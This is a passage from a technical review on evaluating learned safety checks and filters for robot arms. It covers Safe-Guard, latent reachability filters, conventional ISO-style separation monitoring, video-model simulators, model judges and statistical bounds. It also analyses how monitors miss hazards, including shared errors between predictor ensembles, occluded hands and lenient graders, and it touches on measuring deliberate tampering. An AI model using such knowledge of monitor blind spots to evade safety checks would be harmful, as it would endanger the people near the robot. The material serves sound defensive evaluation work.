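On a separate set of 300 questions, Safe-Guard caught 94 of 100 hazards and raised 10 false alarms in 200 safe cases. These are the rates used in the worked example above. Ten general-purpose models that weren't trained for the task, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reached at most 73.0% balanced accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to them because they didn't receive the predicted images. On four tasks it wasn't trained on, Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy fell to 75.9%.

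Shan and colleagues also retrained Safe-Guard with different inputs to measure how much predicted images help. Adding predicted images of the candidate action's own outcome raised balanced accuracy by 4.8 points over current camera views alone. Adding predicted images for the action the policy itself would have taken raised it by only 1.1 points. Candidates in this data were often altered motions, so images predicted for the policy's action could show a different motion from the one being checked. Images of the candidate's own outcome helped more with objects that slip or fall (7.9 points) than with contact (2.6 points), because the commanded arm motion is often enough to predict a collision but not a slip.

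The team also let the robot act, because detection scores don't show whether it causes less harm. They ran 400 simulated trials with each version on four familiar tasks in new scenes. All the checks blocked the same share of chunks.

| Check | Trials with a hazard (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Safe-Guard without predicted images | 16.8 |
| Check modelled on ContactGuard | 15.3 |
| Safe-Guard, future of the policy's own action | 14.8 |
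| Safe-Guard, future of the candidate | 10.8 |

Most of the improvement comes without any imagined future. Adding the candidate's imagined future removes about a third of the remaining hazards, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. The gap between the last two rows is less certain because it is smaller and because the candidates here come from the policy itself, which should make the two futures more alike.

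Blocking at random is a useful control because a robot that retreats often has less time to cause a hazard. In a smaller set of 160 trials, hazards occurred in 39 without a check, 35 with random blocks, 13 with Safe-Guard and 5 with a perfect detector that blocked exactly the hazardous chunks. Some hazards remained even with the perfect detector, perhaps because they arose during a retreat. Task success rose from 82.5% to 85.6% on average.

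The team replayed every chunk to see what it would have done, and found that Safe-Guard had blocked 82.0% of the hazardous ones, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. It missed 18% of the hazards its own robot produced, compared with 7.5% of those in the prepared test set. The choice of threshold may explain part of the difference, and deliberately constructed hazards may also be easier to recognise. If the check in the worked example missed 18% of hazards instead of 6%, about 1% of approved actions would be unsafe, and the chance of at least one unsafe action in 100 approvals would be 63%.

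On a physical arm, the team staged three dangerous situations in 20 layouts each. Hazards occurred in 43 of 60 runs without a check and in 6 of 60 with Safe-Guard, which had been trained further on 258 examples from that robot. Hazards occurred in 19 runs with a depth-camera collision check, 13 with a version of Safe-Guard that lacked predicted images, and 11 with a check modelled on ContactGuard. With 60 runs each, the differences between Safe-Guard and the last two could be due to chance. In ordinary tasks, the arm succeeded in 148 of 200 trials with Safe-Guard and 151 without it.

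### Latent safety filters

WAtcher checks whether the next chunk, which lasts about a second, will cause a hazard. A latent safety filter also checks whether the robot could still avoid a hazard afterwards. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes the version of this filter that later work builds on, which is called LatentSafe in comparisons.

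The filter works on the world model's compressed state $z$. A classifier learns a function $\ell(z)$ that is negative when the state is a failure, such as a spilled cup. The filter then learns a safety value $V$, the worst $\ell$ the robot will meet from here on if it does everything it can to stay safe:

$$V(z_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\; \max_{a} V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the state the world model predicts after action $a$. Suppose $\ell$ is the clearance in metres. In the earlier example, the arm is 0.304 m from the hand but needs 0.32 m to stop. In that state $\ell$ is positive, but $V$ is −0.016 m if braking is the only way to avoid hitting the hand. A check that uses $V$ can therefore block the action that leads to that state.

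Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If that state's value, $V$, is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy chooses the action with the highest $V$. The system learns both $V$ and the backup policy from imagined futures, so both are only as good as the world model. In a simulated driving example from Seo and colleagues, the training data never included a certain dangerous area. When the model imagined driving into it, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot on the other side.

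Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several predictors on the same data and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure in its own right. With $u$ for the disagreement, $\epsilon$ for its limit and $\kappa$ for a positive scaling factor, the filter replaces $\ell$ with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell,\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}.$$

UNISafe also sets $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration, but it calibrates on familiar motions instead of hazards. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter labels a familiar motion as unfamiliar, but not how many dangerous motions it misses.

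The choice of limit matters a great deal. In a test with the simulated car, the calibrated filter wrongly accepted 5% of unsafe states and correctly accepted 93% of safe ones. When the team raised the limit by 0.3, it accepted 57% of the unsafe states. (Seo and colleagues count this mistake as a false positive, while Shan and colleagues use that term for a false alarm on a safe action. Readers who compare published rates need to check which one is meant.)

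In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each method was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success (%) | Failure (%) | Incomplete (%) | Actions overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| LatentSafe | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, with total uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

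The last row uses a cruder measure that also reacts to ordinary randomness in the scene. It has the lowest failure rate but leaves more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. It is better than the row above only if we count a failure as more than 10 times as bad as an incomplete task. The 2-point difference in failure rate between the two rows is also small enough to be chance.

### When the world model is wrong

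Disagreement between predictors fails as a warning if they are all wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal (2026) created such a case in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's predictors had all learned the old speed, so their disagreement stayed below the limit until the car hit the obstacle.

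Cao and Bansal use an error that the robot can observe. At each step, their filter compares the state the model predicted with the state the encoder infers from the new image. It collects recent errors to choose a radius $q$, then looks for the worst safety value within that distance of the next predicted state:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z).$$

When recent predictions were accurate, $q$ is small and the filter hardly interferes. Larger errors increase $q$, so the filter is set for a worse outcome and intervenes earlier. In the slippery area, the prediction error rose sharply and the car turned away in time.

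The second test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the ordinary errors of a trained model, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. The team then made the model worse by giving it old camera images or a mismatched time step. Under these conditions, the new filter completed the most tasks and failed far less often than LatentSafe. UNISafe failed least often, but many of its episodes ended with neither a failure nor a finished task because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and calling the backup policy until the arm stalled.

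UNISafe was therefore overconfident with the car and too cautious with the arm. In the vase task under the worsened conditions, it had the lowest failure rate, but most of the difference in success rates came from stalled robots, so both rates are needed to judge it. Cao and Bansal argue that a failure is worse than a stall because a toppled vase stays broken, while a stalled robot can try again. This seems right for the vase, but a robot that stalls while holding hot tea above someone's hand is still unsafe.

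On a physical arm, the team replayed recorded attempts to toss a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, the team replayed 20 failures and 20 successes, and counted how many failures each filter rescued and how many successes it left intact. With familiar motions, every filter rescued a good number of failures. With camera images that were 10 steps old (two thirds of a second), the best of the older filters rescued half as many as the new one. Because these were replays, the test did not penalize filters that tend to stall the robot.

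The guarantee behind the new filter is looser than it may sound. It limits the share of time steps in which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the vase task, that limit is

$$0.30 + \frac{17}{T}$$

for an episode of $T$ steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 95%. In a 100-step episode, the error may therefore exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps. The limit concerns errors in the compressed state, so it doesn't translate into a collision rate. It also assumes that the robot's behaviour resembles the calibration runs, which the filter's own interventions can change, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge.

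The observed error can also miss hazards, because the filter compares the prediction with the encoder's estimate, not with the real scene. If a sleeve hides the fingers and the encoder drops them, neither the prediction nor the estimate includes a hand. The error is then small, so the filter treats the prediction as reliable and approves the motion.

### Do conventional methods make the check unnecessary?

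Factories have long used methods that don't rely on learned predictions to keep robot arms from injuring people. An engineer could reasonably object that preventing collisions and limiting force are solved problems, and that a conventional safety layer beneath the learned model makes the model's mistakes harmless. If so, false approvals matter much less than this section implies.

Speed-and-separation monitoring is one such layer. It slows the robot so that it can always stop before it gets too close to a person. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest permitted speed:

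$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (b\,t_r)^2 + 2b\,(d - C)} - b\,t_r - v_h.$$

This formula is the stopping-distance rule solved for speed, with a person approaching at $v_h$ and a minimum distance $C$. It describes the robot only by its reaction time $t_r$ and braking rate $b$, and uses no learned dynamics. With the values Parma and colleagues used ($v_h$ = 1.6 m/s, $t_r$ = 0.15 s, $b$ = 2.5 m/s² and $C$ = 0.25 m), the arm may not move towards a person closer than 0.49 m. In the cup scene the hand is 0.40 m away, so the arm stands still. The arm may approach at 0.8 m/s only when the person is at least 1.25 m away.

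That is safe, but the robot gets much less done. In a simulation of about four hours of pick-and-place tasks with a person nearby, the robot ran at 15% of its normal speed on average and completed 41 rounds. Another controller, which used a control barrier function, completed 994 rounds but strayed further from its planned path.

A control barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The controller picks the command closest to the desired one that satisfies

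$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

so $h$ may shrink only slowly when it is already small. Suppose $h$ is the clearance minus 0.10 m, $\gamma$ is 2 per second and the hand stays still. The arm may then approach at 0.6 m/s from 0.40 m away, but only at 0.2 m/s from 0.20 m away, and it never gets closer than 0.10 m. This simple version assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. Parma and colleagues instead define $h$ through the smallest distance the arm would reach during an emergency stop, which includes its braking and the person's movement.

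Both methods avoid errors in a predicted future, but they still need to know where the person is. Parma and colleagues used a camera that tracks 18 points on the body, including the wrists but no fingers, and a radar sensor to confirm the person's position. Because the fingers aren't tracked, the minimum distance has to allow for the length of a hand. An error in the hand's measured position affects the formula just as it affects a learned check. A factory can reduce this problem with sensors that are separate from the learned model, and suppliers now offer certified systems for tracking people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also ties speed-and-separation monitoring more closely to functional safety, which concerns whether protective equipment works when needed. Limits on contact force need even less information,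 because the robot can enforce them without detecting the person.

Conventional methods also need a constraint that someone can write down. "Stay 0.25 m from any person" is easy to specify, but it is much harder to specify, in terms of positions and speeds, when a towel will slip, a tower will topple or a mug will fall off its hook.

The WAtcher experiments let us test the objection directly. Shan and colleagues gave a conventional collision layer the exact positions of everything in the simulator and had it block as often as Safe-Guard. Without a check, 52 of 400 trials had a contact hazard and 56 had an object lose its support. The conventional layer reduced contact hazards to 11 but losses of support only to 49. Safe-Guard reduced losses of support to 25, and its total of 43 hazardous trials implies about 18 with contact. The objection therefore holds for contact, at least when the conventional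 layer has perfect knowledge of the scene, but not for loss of support.

An engineer would want both layers, so the evaluator should test them together as well as separately. If a learned check misses 6% of collisions and a conventional one misses 10%, the pair would miss 0.6% if their errors were independent. But suppose both locate the hand with the same camera, and a sleeve hides the hand in 4% of the dangerous cases. Both layers then approve the motion in all of those cases, so the pair misses at least 4%.

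## Designing and reporting an evaluation

Before testing the cup-carrying arm, a laboratory should write down the claim it hopes to support. Showing that the model predicts the hand's position one second ahead to within 2 cm, for example, does not establish that the arm touches a hand in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries, because the second claim is about executed paths and needs different evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that every safety conclusion name the hazard, the versions of the model and controller, the amount of testing, and the source of the safety verdicts, which may be a simulator, a tracking system, a written rule or a human judge.

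### Seven families of measurements

In their survey of July 2026, Liu and colleagues sort the possible measurements into seven families:

- Task utility: success, reward, progress and completion time.
- Safety violation: collisions, forbidden contacts, unsafe distances, broken rules and cumulative cost.
- Prediction quality: next-state error, rollout divergence and violations of physical law.
- Predictive safety: false approvals, the share of hazards in which the safety check intervenes, and calibration.
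- Defence cost: false blocks, computing time, slow recovery and lost task success.
- Attack success: how often deliberate tampering has its intended effect.
- Stealth and persistence: how hard the tampering is to detect and how long its effects last.

A laboratory that studies only ordinary errors can leave out the last two, but it needs the other five together. Without task utility, for example, an arm that never moves would look safe.

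### Four steps

Liu and colleagues also propose a protocol. They wrote it for deliberate attacks, but it works for ordinary faults with small changes:

1. State where the problem enters the system and which property it affects. For example, a sleeve covers the fingers, which affects the estimated position of the hand.
2. For every test episode, log the imagined future, the safety decision and the executed path together.
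3. Search over poses, layouts and lighting instead of averaging over a fixed set of tests, because the same disturbance can be harmless in one scene and dangerous in another.
4. Keep testing after the disturbance ends, and report how long the system took to detect it and to recover.

The fourth step matters most for robots that learn from their own experience. If the arm brushes the covered fingers before delivering the cup and the robot stores the episode as a normal success, later training may teach the model that the space was empty.

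Liu and colleagues write that the protocol only changes what researchers log and report, and needs no new infrastructure. This is true in a simulator, but tests on a physical robot also need a separate tracking system.

### A log record for the cup scene

In this invented record of one decision, the arm approaches at 0.8 m/s and plans to stop short of the hand. Its reaction time and brakes are the same as before.

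| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Versions and conditions | Model, planner, check and controller versions; sleeve over the fingers |
| Camera image taken | 12.00 s |
| Distance to the hand, robot's estimate | 0.40 m |
| Distance to the hand, separate tracker | 0.30 m |
| Candidate motions | All of them, with predicted clearance and score |
| Imagined future of the chosen motion | Arm stops after 0.32 m, lowest clearance 0.08 m |
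| Safety decision at 12.06 s | Approved, because the predicted clearance is above the 0.05 m limit |
| Brakes act | 12.20 s, as planned |
| Executed path | Arm touches the hand at 12.46 s, at 0.28 m/s, with a peak force of 130 N |
| Task result | Cup delivered |

This is a false approval and an unsafe success. The arm moved exactly as the model predicted until it made contact, so the cause is an error in the estimated position of the hand.

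Other collisions would leave different records. In each row below, the tracker puts the hand 0.30 m away when the image is taken, and the arm then hits it.

| What went wrong | Estimated distance | Predicted lowest clearance | Telling entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimate | 0.40 m | 0.08 m | Estimate and tracker differ by 0.10 m |
| Prediction | 0.30 m | 0.08 m | Model imagines a stop after 0.22 m, but the arm needs 0.32 m |
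| Choice and safety check | 0.30 m | Contact | Planner ranks the motion first and the check approves it |
| Late command | 0.30 m | 0.09 m | Arm moves at 0.6 m/s and the brakes act 0.2 s late |
| Movement of the hand | 0.30 m | 0.09 m | Brakes act on time, but the hand moves 0.10 m towards the arm |

Each of the five cases needs a different repair, but a log of only the contact and the task result would be the same for all of them. If a robot produces no imagined future, the evaluator can't tell a wrong prediction from a bad choice, but can still recognise a wrong estimate if the robot outputs its estimates.

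The record shows where an error entered but not what caused it. A sleeve and a tampered camera could produce the same wrong distance, so in the first step the evaluator declares any disturbance in advance.

Clock times are needed because, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* points out, collision rates and counts of slips don't show when the risk first appeared or whether the robot intervened before the harm. Wang and colleagues define three intervals that capture this timing. Detection latency runs from the start of the hazard to the first alert that the system can act on. Intervention latency runs from the alert until a stop or backup takes effect, and recovery time runs until the robot is back in a safe state and working normally. The hazard's start time has to come from the tracker or an observer, because detection latency would always be zero if the start time came from the robot's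 own alarm.

The evaluator also needs the motions that the planner rejected. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators run a fixed set of candidates from the same starting state, both in the learned model and in an independent simulator or controlled test bed. If $\hat\tau$ is the candidate that the learned model selects, $\tau^*$ is the best feasible one, and $U_{\text{ref}}$ is the utility according to the independent reference, then the selection regret is

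$$U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau).$$

In the planner example, the utility of each of the six invented motions is its reward minus its true cost. The planner chose the motion straight past the fingertips, which has a utility of 4. The best feasible motions have a utility of 7, so the regret is 3. Regret can be zero even when every candidate is unsafe, so Wang and colleagues also ask evaluators to report how often the candidates include a known safe alternative.

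### Do public benchmarks supply such logs?

According to Liu and colleagues, no public benchmark provides logs that pair the predicted risk with the safety check's decision and the executed outcome. Without such logs, nobody can compare false approval rates across systems. They also report that no existing benchmark measures how tampering changes the imagined future, and that no reusable test beds exist for faults that enter during training or through feedback.

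In later work, Wang and colleagues largely agree. They found no established protocol for comparing a model's ranking of candidates with independent outcomes, and call for a common format that links observations, predictions, choices and physical results.

Several newer works supply some of what is missing. *MANIGUARD* is public and monitors the executed path at every step, both in simulation and on a physical arm. It found safety violations in 6% to 21% of successful episodes. According to *SafeStage*, OopsieVerse measures mechanical, heat and liquid damage to objects as a continuous loss of "health". These records cover only what the robot did, which is half of the pair.

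Other evaluations test the prediction itself. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) reports a "false-safe execution rate", the share of unsafe cases that a system decides to execute, on 600 safe and 2,400 unsafe examples, but its agents operate websites, not robots or vehicles. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests whether risk predictions are reliable at several horizons, partly in simulated households. Its predictions are verdicts with explanations in text, so they contain no path to compare with a robot arm's motion. In that study, heavier use of predictions didn't steadily improve safety and could reduce task completion.

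WAtcher comes closest, because Shan and colleagues trained its safety check on examples that link a candidate action and its imagined outcome to the physical event that followed. The survey's claim therefore no longer holds if it means that nobody has collected such data for robot arms. It still seems broadly right about public benchmarks, because one team built this dataset to train its own check, and it is not a shared standard on which others report results. Laboratories that want to compare their robots will probably need to agree on a log format first.

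### Physics simulators

A physics simulator, which calculates motion from equations, lets the evaluator replay every candidate from the same state and records every contact. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), which proposes a safety check, contrasts the simulated benchmark LIBERO, which has exact contact labels, with DROID, a collection of real recordings in which contact has to be inferred from the robot's joint sensors.

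Simulators are less reliable for measuring the force of a contact than for detecting that it happened. *Alpha* (2026), a framework for testing robots controlled by language models, counts a contact as violent only above 3,000 N because ordinary grasps in its simulator produce 2,000 to 2,600 N. That threshold is more than 20 times the 140 N limit for a clamped hand. Evaluators can use it to distinguish a crash from a grasp in that simulator, but not to determine whether a real hand would be hurt.

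The contact force measured in a simulator can depend on the time step. If the simulator stops a 3 kg arm moving at 0.8 m/s within a single step, the average force over that step is 576 N at 240 steps per second, but 144 N for the same collision at 60 steps per second.

Averaging can also hide dangerous forces. *CrossSafe* (2026), a study of safety filters for several kinds of robot, takes the largest force in each frame, then each episode's median over the frames with contact, and then the mean over 50 episodes, counting episodes without a collision as zero. If an episode has five contact frames of 20, 20, 30, 30 and 400 N, its median is 30 N, which hides the 400 N peak. If 5 of the 50 episodes have a median of 100 N and the rest have no contact, the published force is 10 N. This may be a fair way to compare filters, but the result is not comparable to an injury limit.

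A collision rate depends on the simulator's settings and on what counts as a collision. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building, examines both effects. One setting determines whether a robot that hits a wall stops or slides along it. A robot that slides can reach the goal despite repeated collisions. The evaluator should publish the settings and the definition of a collision, including the rule for when to count several contacts as one. *Alpha*, for example, treats contacts within about 0.06 s of each other as one event.

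### Hardware with limits on force and speed

At least some tests must use a real arm so that they include its actual delays, friction and worn brakes. Wang and colleagues suggest moving from replays and simulation to a restricted test area with clear rules for when a person takes over.

Limits that protect people and equipment during a test also affect which faults the test can find. Suppose a software fault increases a robot arm's reaction time from 0.2 s to 0.7 s. At 0.25 m/s, the arm then needs 0.19 m to stop, well short of a hand 0.40 m away. At 0.8 m/s, it needs 0.72 m and hits the hand. A laboratory that tests only at the lower speed would miss the fault, so it should either test at working speed against a dummy hand or limit the robot to the tested speed in use. A force cap used only during testing causes a similar problem.

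### Testing a robot inside a video model

A learned video simulator can test a robot's policy in situations that are hard to simulate with equations and too dangerous to stage. It predicts what the robot's cameras would see after each command, the policy responds to the predicted images, and the cycle repeats without any physical motion.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tests robot policies in a simulator built from the video generator Veo 2. The Google DeepMind team trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it predicts four camera views from a starting image and a series of robot poses. They used this simulator to test eight versions of a vision-language-action model for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode lasted 8 seconds, and people judged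 whether the task succeeded. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

One of their measures, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), asks how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each of $n$ policies, it takes the largest real difference in success rate from any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side, then averages:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \Big( |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j] \Big).$$

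$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. If two policies succeed 70% and 60% of the time and the simulator ranks them in the opposite order, the MMRV is 0.10. The MMRV is zero when the simulator ranks all the policies correctly.

In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and tested the best version again. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the unfamiliar object most. The MMRV was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. If that correlation covers only the four kinds of change, it is weak evidence, because unrelated numbers would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about 14% of the time.

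The team also used edited images to look for unsafe behavior. In the video, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close it. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

These two results are useful warnings that don't depend on trusting the video model, because the team confirmed them on hardware. But two examples don't establish a rate. To find out how many dangers the simulator misses, evaluators would have to run the real robot in scenes where the video showed nothing wrong. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate, and in one video an object appears from nowhere.

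### Agreement on success is not agreement on danger

Other learned simulators have since matched measured success rates more closely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success for six policies in 90 sessions each and reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. Its simulator received the commands for each session in advance, so the policies did not react to its predicted images. *PrimeSim* (2026) let eight policies react to predicted images and ranked them exactly as a physics simulator did, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. A second video model in the same test ranked the policies mostly correctly but rated the three best 12 to 18 points too low.

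Simulators can also rate policies too high. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that a baseline video model generated successful endings for failed grasps. According to the line fitted to that model's results, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. Since some simulators rate policies too low and others too high, an evaluator can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the error for each simulator.

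For safety, the way a robot fails matters more than how often it succeeds. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether policies fail for the same reasons, and start to fail under the same conditions, in seven world models as in reference environments. Good agreement on success rates did not ensure agreement on either. In one example, moving a basket made the policy fail in the reference environment, but the world model still predicted success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) states that a simulator should preserve real-world risks as well as the ranking of policies, but its main measure is still agreement on success.

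A low collision count in a generated video proves little on its own. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) warns against treating a high collision-safety score as evidence of good prediction, because a motion can avoid every collision and still go to the wrong place.

### The circularity problem

If the robot plans with a world model, a video simulator tests one learned model inside another. Suppose each of 100 motions would cause an accident. The robot's model fails to predict 20 of these accidents, so the robot executes those 20 motions. The simulator also fails to show 20 of the 100 accidents. If the two models' errors are independent, the simulator shows about 16 of the robot's 20 accidents. If both models were trained on similar videos and miss the same 20 accidents, the simulator shows none of them, and the robot gets a perfect score.

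Wang and colleagues therefore tie the value of such a test to the simulator's independence from the system under test. Separate training data and a different kind of simulator both help. The final test also shouldn't use the simulator in which the policy was trained. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that training inside a world model optimises the policy against that model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

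Before testing, an evaluator can partly measure how often the simulator misses accidents by replaying the commands from recorded accidents in it. If the simulator reproduces only 14 of 20 known accidents, a later test that finds no accidents is much weaker evidence of safety. Learned simulators are still useful for finding failures with few resources, provided that someone confirms the failures outside the simulator.

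### Checking the judge

Thousands of episodes are too many for people to review, so researchers often train a model to grade them. *JailWAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for world-action models. It takes as input a chart of the arm's path, drawn from the motor commands, and assigns one of three severity levels. Level 0 is safe behaviour. Level 1 is "motion failure", such as an arm that freezes or repeats the same movement. Level 2 is "catastrophic risk", which includes collisions and erratic swings.

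The judge agreed with people on 90.7% of 300 samples, 100 from each level, but recognised only 72% of the samples from Level 2, the worst level. These figures imply 28 errors in total and 28 missed Level 2 samples, so every error was a Level 2 motion graded too low. If Level 2 made up 1% of the samples instead of a third, a judge with the same error rate at each level would be 99.7% accurate and would still miss 28% of the worst cases. An evaluator should therefore publish the recall for each level.

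Model judges seem to be typically more lenient than people. When people corrected the first labels from a general-purpose model, the share of Level 2 labels rose from 15.9% to 26.6%. *RoboWorld* (2026) found the same leniency in its judge, which sometimes gave high marks for task completion to videos in which almost nothing had moved.

If the judge flags a share $q$ of all episodes, catches a share $R$ of the truly dangerous ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the true rate is

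$$\frac{q - f}{R - f}.$$

Suppose the judge flags $q$ = 8% of all episodes and $R$ = 72% of the dangerous ones. If it never flags a safe episode, the true rate of dangerous episodes is 11%. If it flags $f$ = 2% of safe episodes, the true rate is 8.6%. False flags matter more when danger is rarer. With the same $R$ and $f$ = 2%, a judge that flags 2.5% of all episodes implies that only about 0.7% of all episodes are dangerous, so most of the flags are false.

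Human judges need precautions too. For the physical tests of WAtcher, Shan and colleagues had two observers count hazards from video without knowing whether the safety check was on.

*JailWAM* also shows what an open-loop test can miss. It used the judge to screen 100 test cases by the model's initial commands, and ran only the 21 suspicious ones in a closed-loop simulator. This cut the time from 9.15 to 3.66 hours, but found only 17 of the 23 unsafe cases found by running all 100 in closed loop. Most of the six missed cases looked safe at first and became unsafe as the model reacted to new images. With only 23 unsafe cases, the true share of unsafe cases that screening misses could be from about 10% to 48%. Screening is a reasonable way to find failures, but estimating a rate also requires running some of the cases that passed.

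The headline rate in *JailWAM* combines Levels 1 and 2, so it counts a stalled arm the same as a collision. For Cosmos Policy in one simulator, this rate reached 46.5%, and all of those cases were motion failures. Stalls can be dangerous too, but evaluations should report them in a separate column.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the arm makes 20 deliveries and never touches the hand. If it had a collision rate of $p$, the chance of 20 clean trials in a row would be $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run becomes so unlikely that its chance is only 5%. For $n$ independent trials,

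$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 20 trials the bound is 13.9%. The table also gives the bound after one collision.

| Trials | Upper bound with no collision | Upper bound with one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

To support the claim of fewer than 1 contact in 1,000 deliveries made at the start of this section, the laboratory would need about 3,000 trials without a contact.

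A small test can be enough for a comparison. In *CarryOn* (2026), a physical robot completed its task without contact in 0 of 20 trials when an obstacle stood in the way, and in 20 of 20 after the developers added a safety layer. The layer clearly helped, but the robot's failure rate with it could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, a robot that meets ten such obstacles a day would fail more than once a day on average.

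The same bound applies to judges. In *JailWAM*, the judge gave none of the 200 milder samples the worst grade, but it could still make that error on up to 1.5% of milder samples. At that rate, if only 1% of episodes are truly catastrophic, false flags would outnumber correct ones.

The formula assumes independent trials. If a laboratory runs each of 10 layouts 30 times and the layout alone decides the outcome, it has 10 independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. New layouts therefore provide more information than repeats.

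The bound also assumes that the laboratory fixed the number of trials in advance. An arm that collides in 10% of trials has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a collision. If the laboratory makes a small change after each failed series and starts again, and none of the changes helps, the chance of at least one collision-free series in five attempts is 48%. The laboratory should report the failed series too. If a change alters the robot's behaviour, earlier trials no longer count towards the bound for the new version.

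Finally, a rate needs a clear denominator. One contact in 300 deliveries may be one in 20 opportunities for contact if the hand was within reach in only 20 deliveries. Wang and colleagues list several possible denominators, including episodes, distance, operating hours and opportunities for contact.

### Searching for danger and sampling ordinary use

A random sample of deliveries shows how often the robot arm causes harm in ordinary use, while a search for dangerous conditions shows how it can cause harm. The two methods give different rates of harm for the same arm, and neither can replace the other.

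Suppose a sleeve hides the hand in 1% of ordinary deliveries. The arm hits a hidden hand 20% of the time and a visible one 0.1% of the time. The ordinary collision rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.3\%.$$

In a test set where half the hands are hidden, the collision rate is about 10%, over 30 times the rate in ordinary deliveries. Both numbers are correct. In 1,000 ordinary deliveries, the evaluator would see about three collisions and only ten hidden hands, too few to discover that sleeves are the main problem. A test with 500 hidden hands would produce about 100 collisions, enough to make the problem with sleeves obvious.

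An evaluator can convert the second result into the first by weighting each trial. If condition $x_i$ has probability $p(x_i)$ in ordinary use and $q(x_i)$ in the test set, and $F_i$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the estimated ordinary rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Each trial with a hidden hand gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each trial with a visible hand gets 1.98. On average, this recovers the 0.3%. But the weights depend on knowing how often sleeves hide hands. If the true share is 5% instead of 1%, the ordinary rate is 1.1% rather than 0.3%. The 500 visible hands would produce only about half a collision on average, so that part of the estimate is very uncertain.

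Weighting doesn't work for a search that keeps changing the scene until something goes wrong, because $q$ is then unknown. Such a search produces a list of failures, but its failure rate depends mostly on how hard the team searched. Rates from scenes that designers fill with hazards need the same caution. For example, in a simulated comparison in *CarryOn*, a policy trained on collision-free demonstrations broke a safety rule in 52.6% of episodes.

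Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for normal operation, natural changes such as a new kitchen, rare hazards, and deliberate tampering that the evaluator has authorised. A single average over all four would depend mainly on how many tests of each kind the laboratory ran.

### What to report

| Number | Question it answers | Publish it with |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe successes, safe and unsafe failures | Did the robot do the task, and did it do it safely? | Number of episodes; stalls counted separately |
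| Lowest clearance and stopping margin | How close did the executed path come to harm? | Worst 1% of episodes |
| Contacts, contact speed and peak force | How bad were the collisions? | Sampling rate and rule for merging contacts |
| Position error and share of missed objects | Did the robot know where the hand was? | Results for hidden and visible hands |
| Missed-hazard rate | Did the imagined future show the accident? | Prediction horizon; false alarms |
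| Extra cost and selection regret | Did the planner pass over a safer motion? | Share of decisions with a safe candidate |
| Share of unsafe actions approved | How well does the safety check detect danger? | Method for labelling blocked actions |
| Share of approved actions that were unsafe | How far can a person rely on an approval? | Share of proposed actions that were unsafe |
| Detection and intervention latency | Did the response come in time? | Time left before contact |
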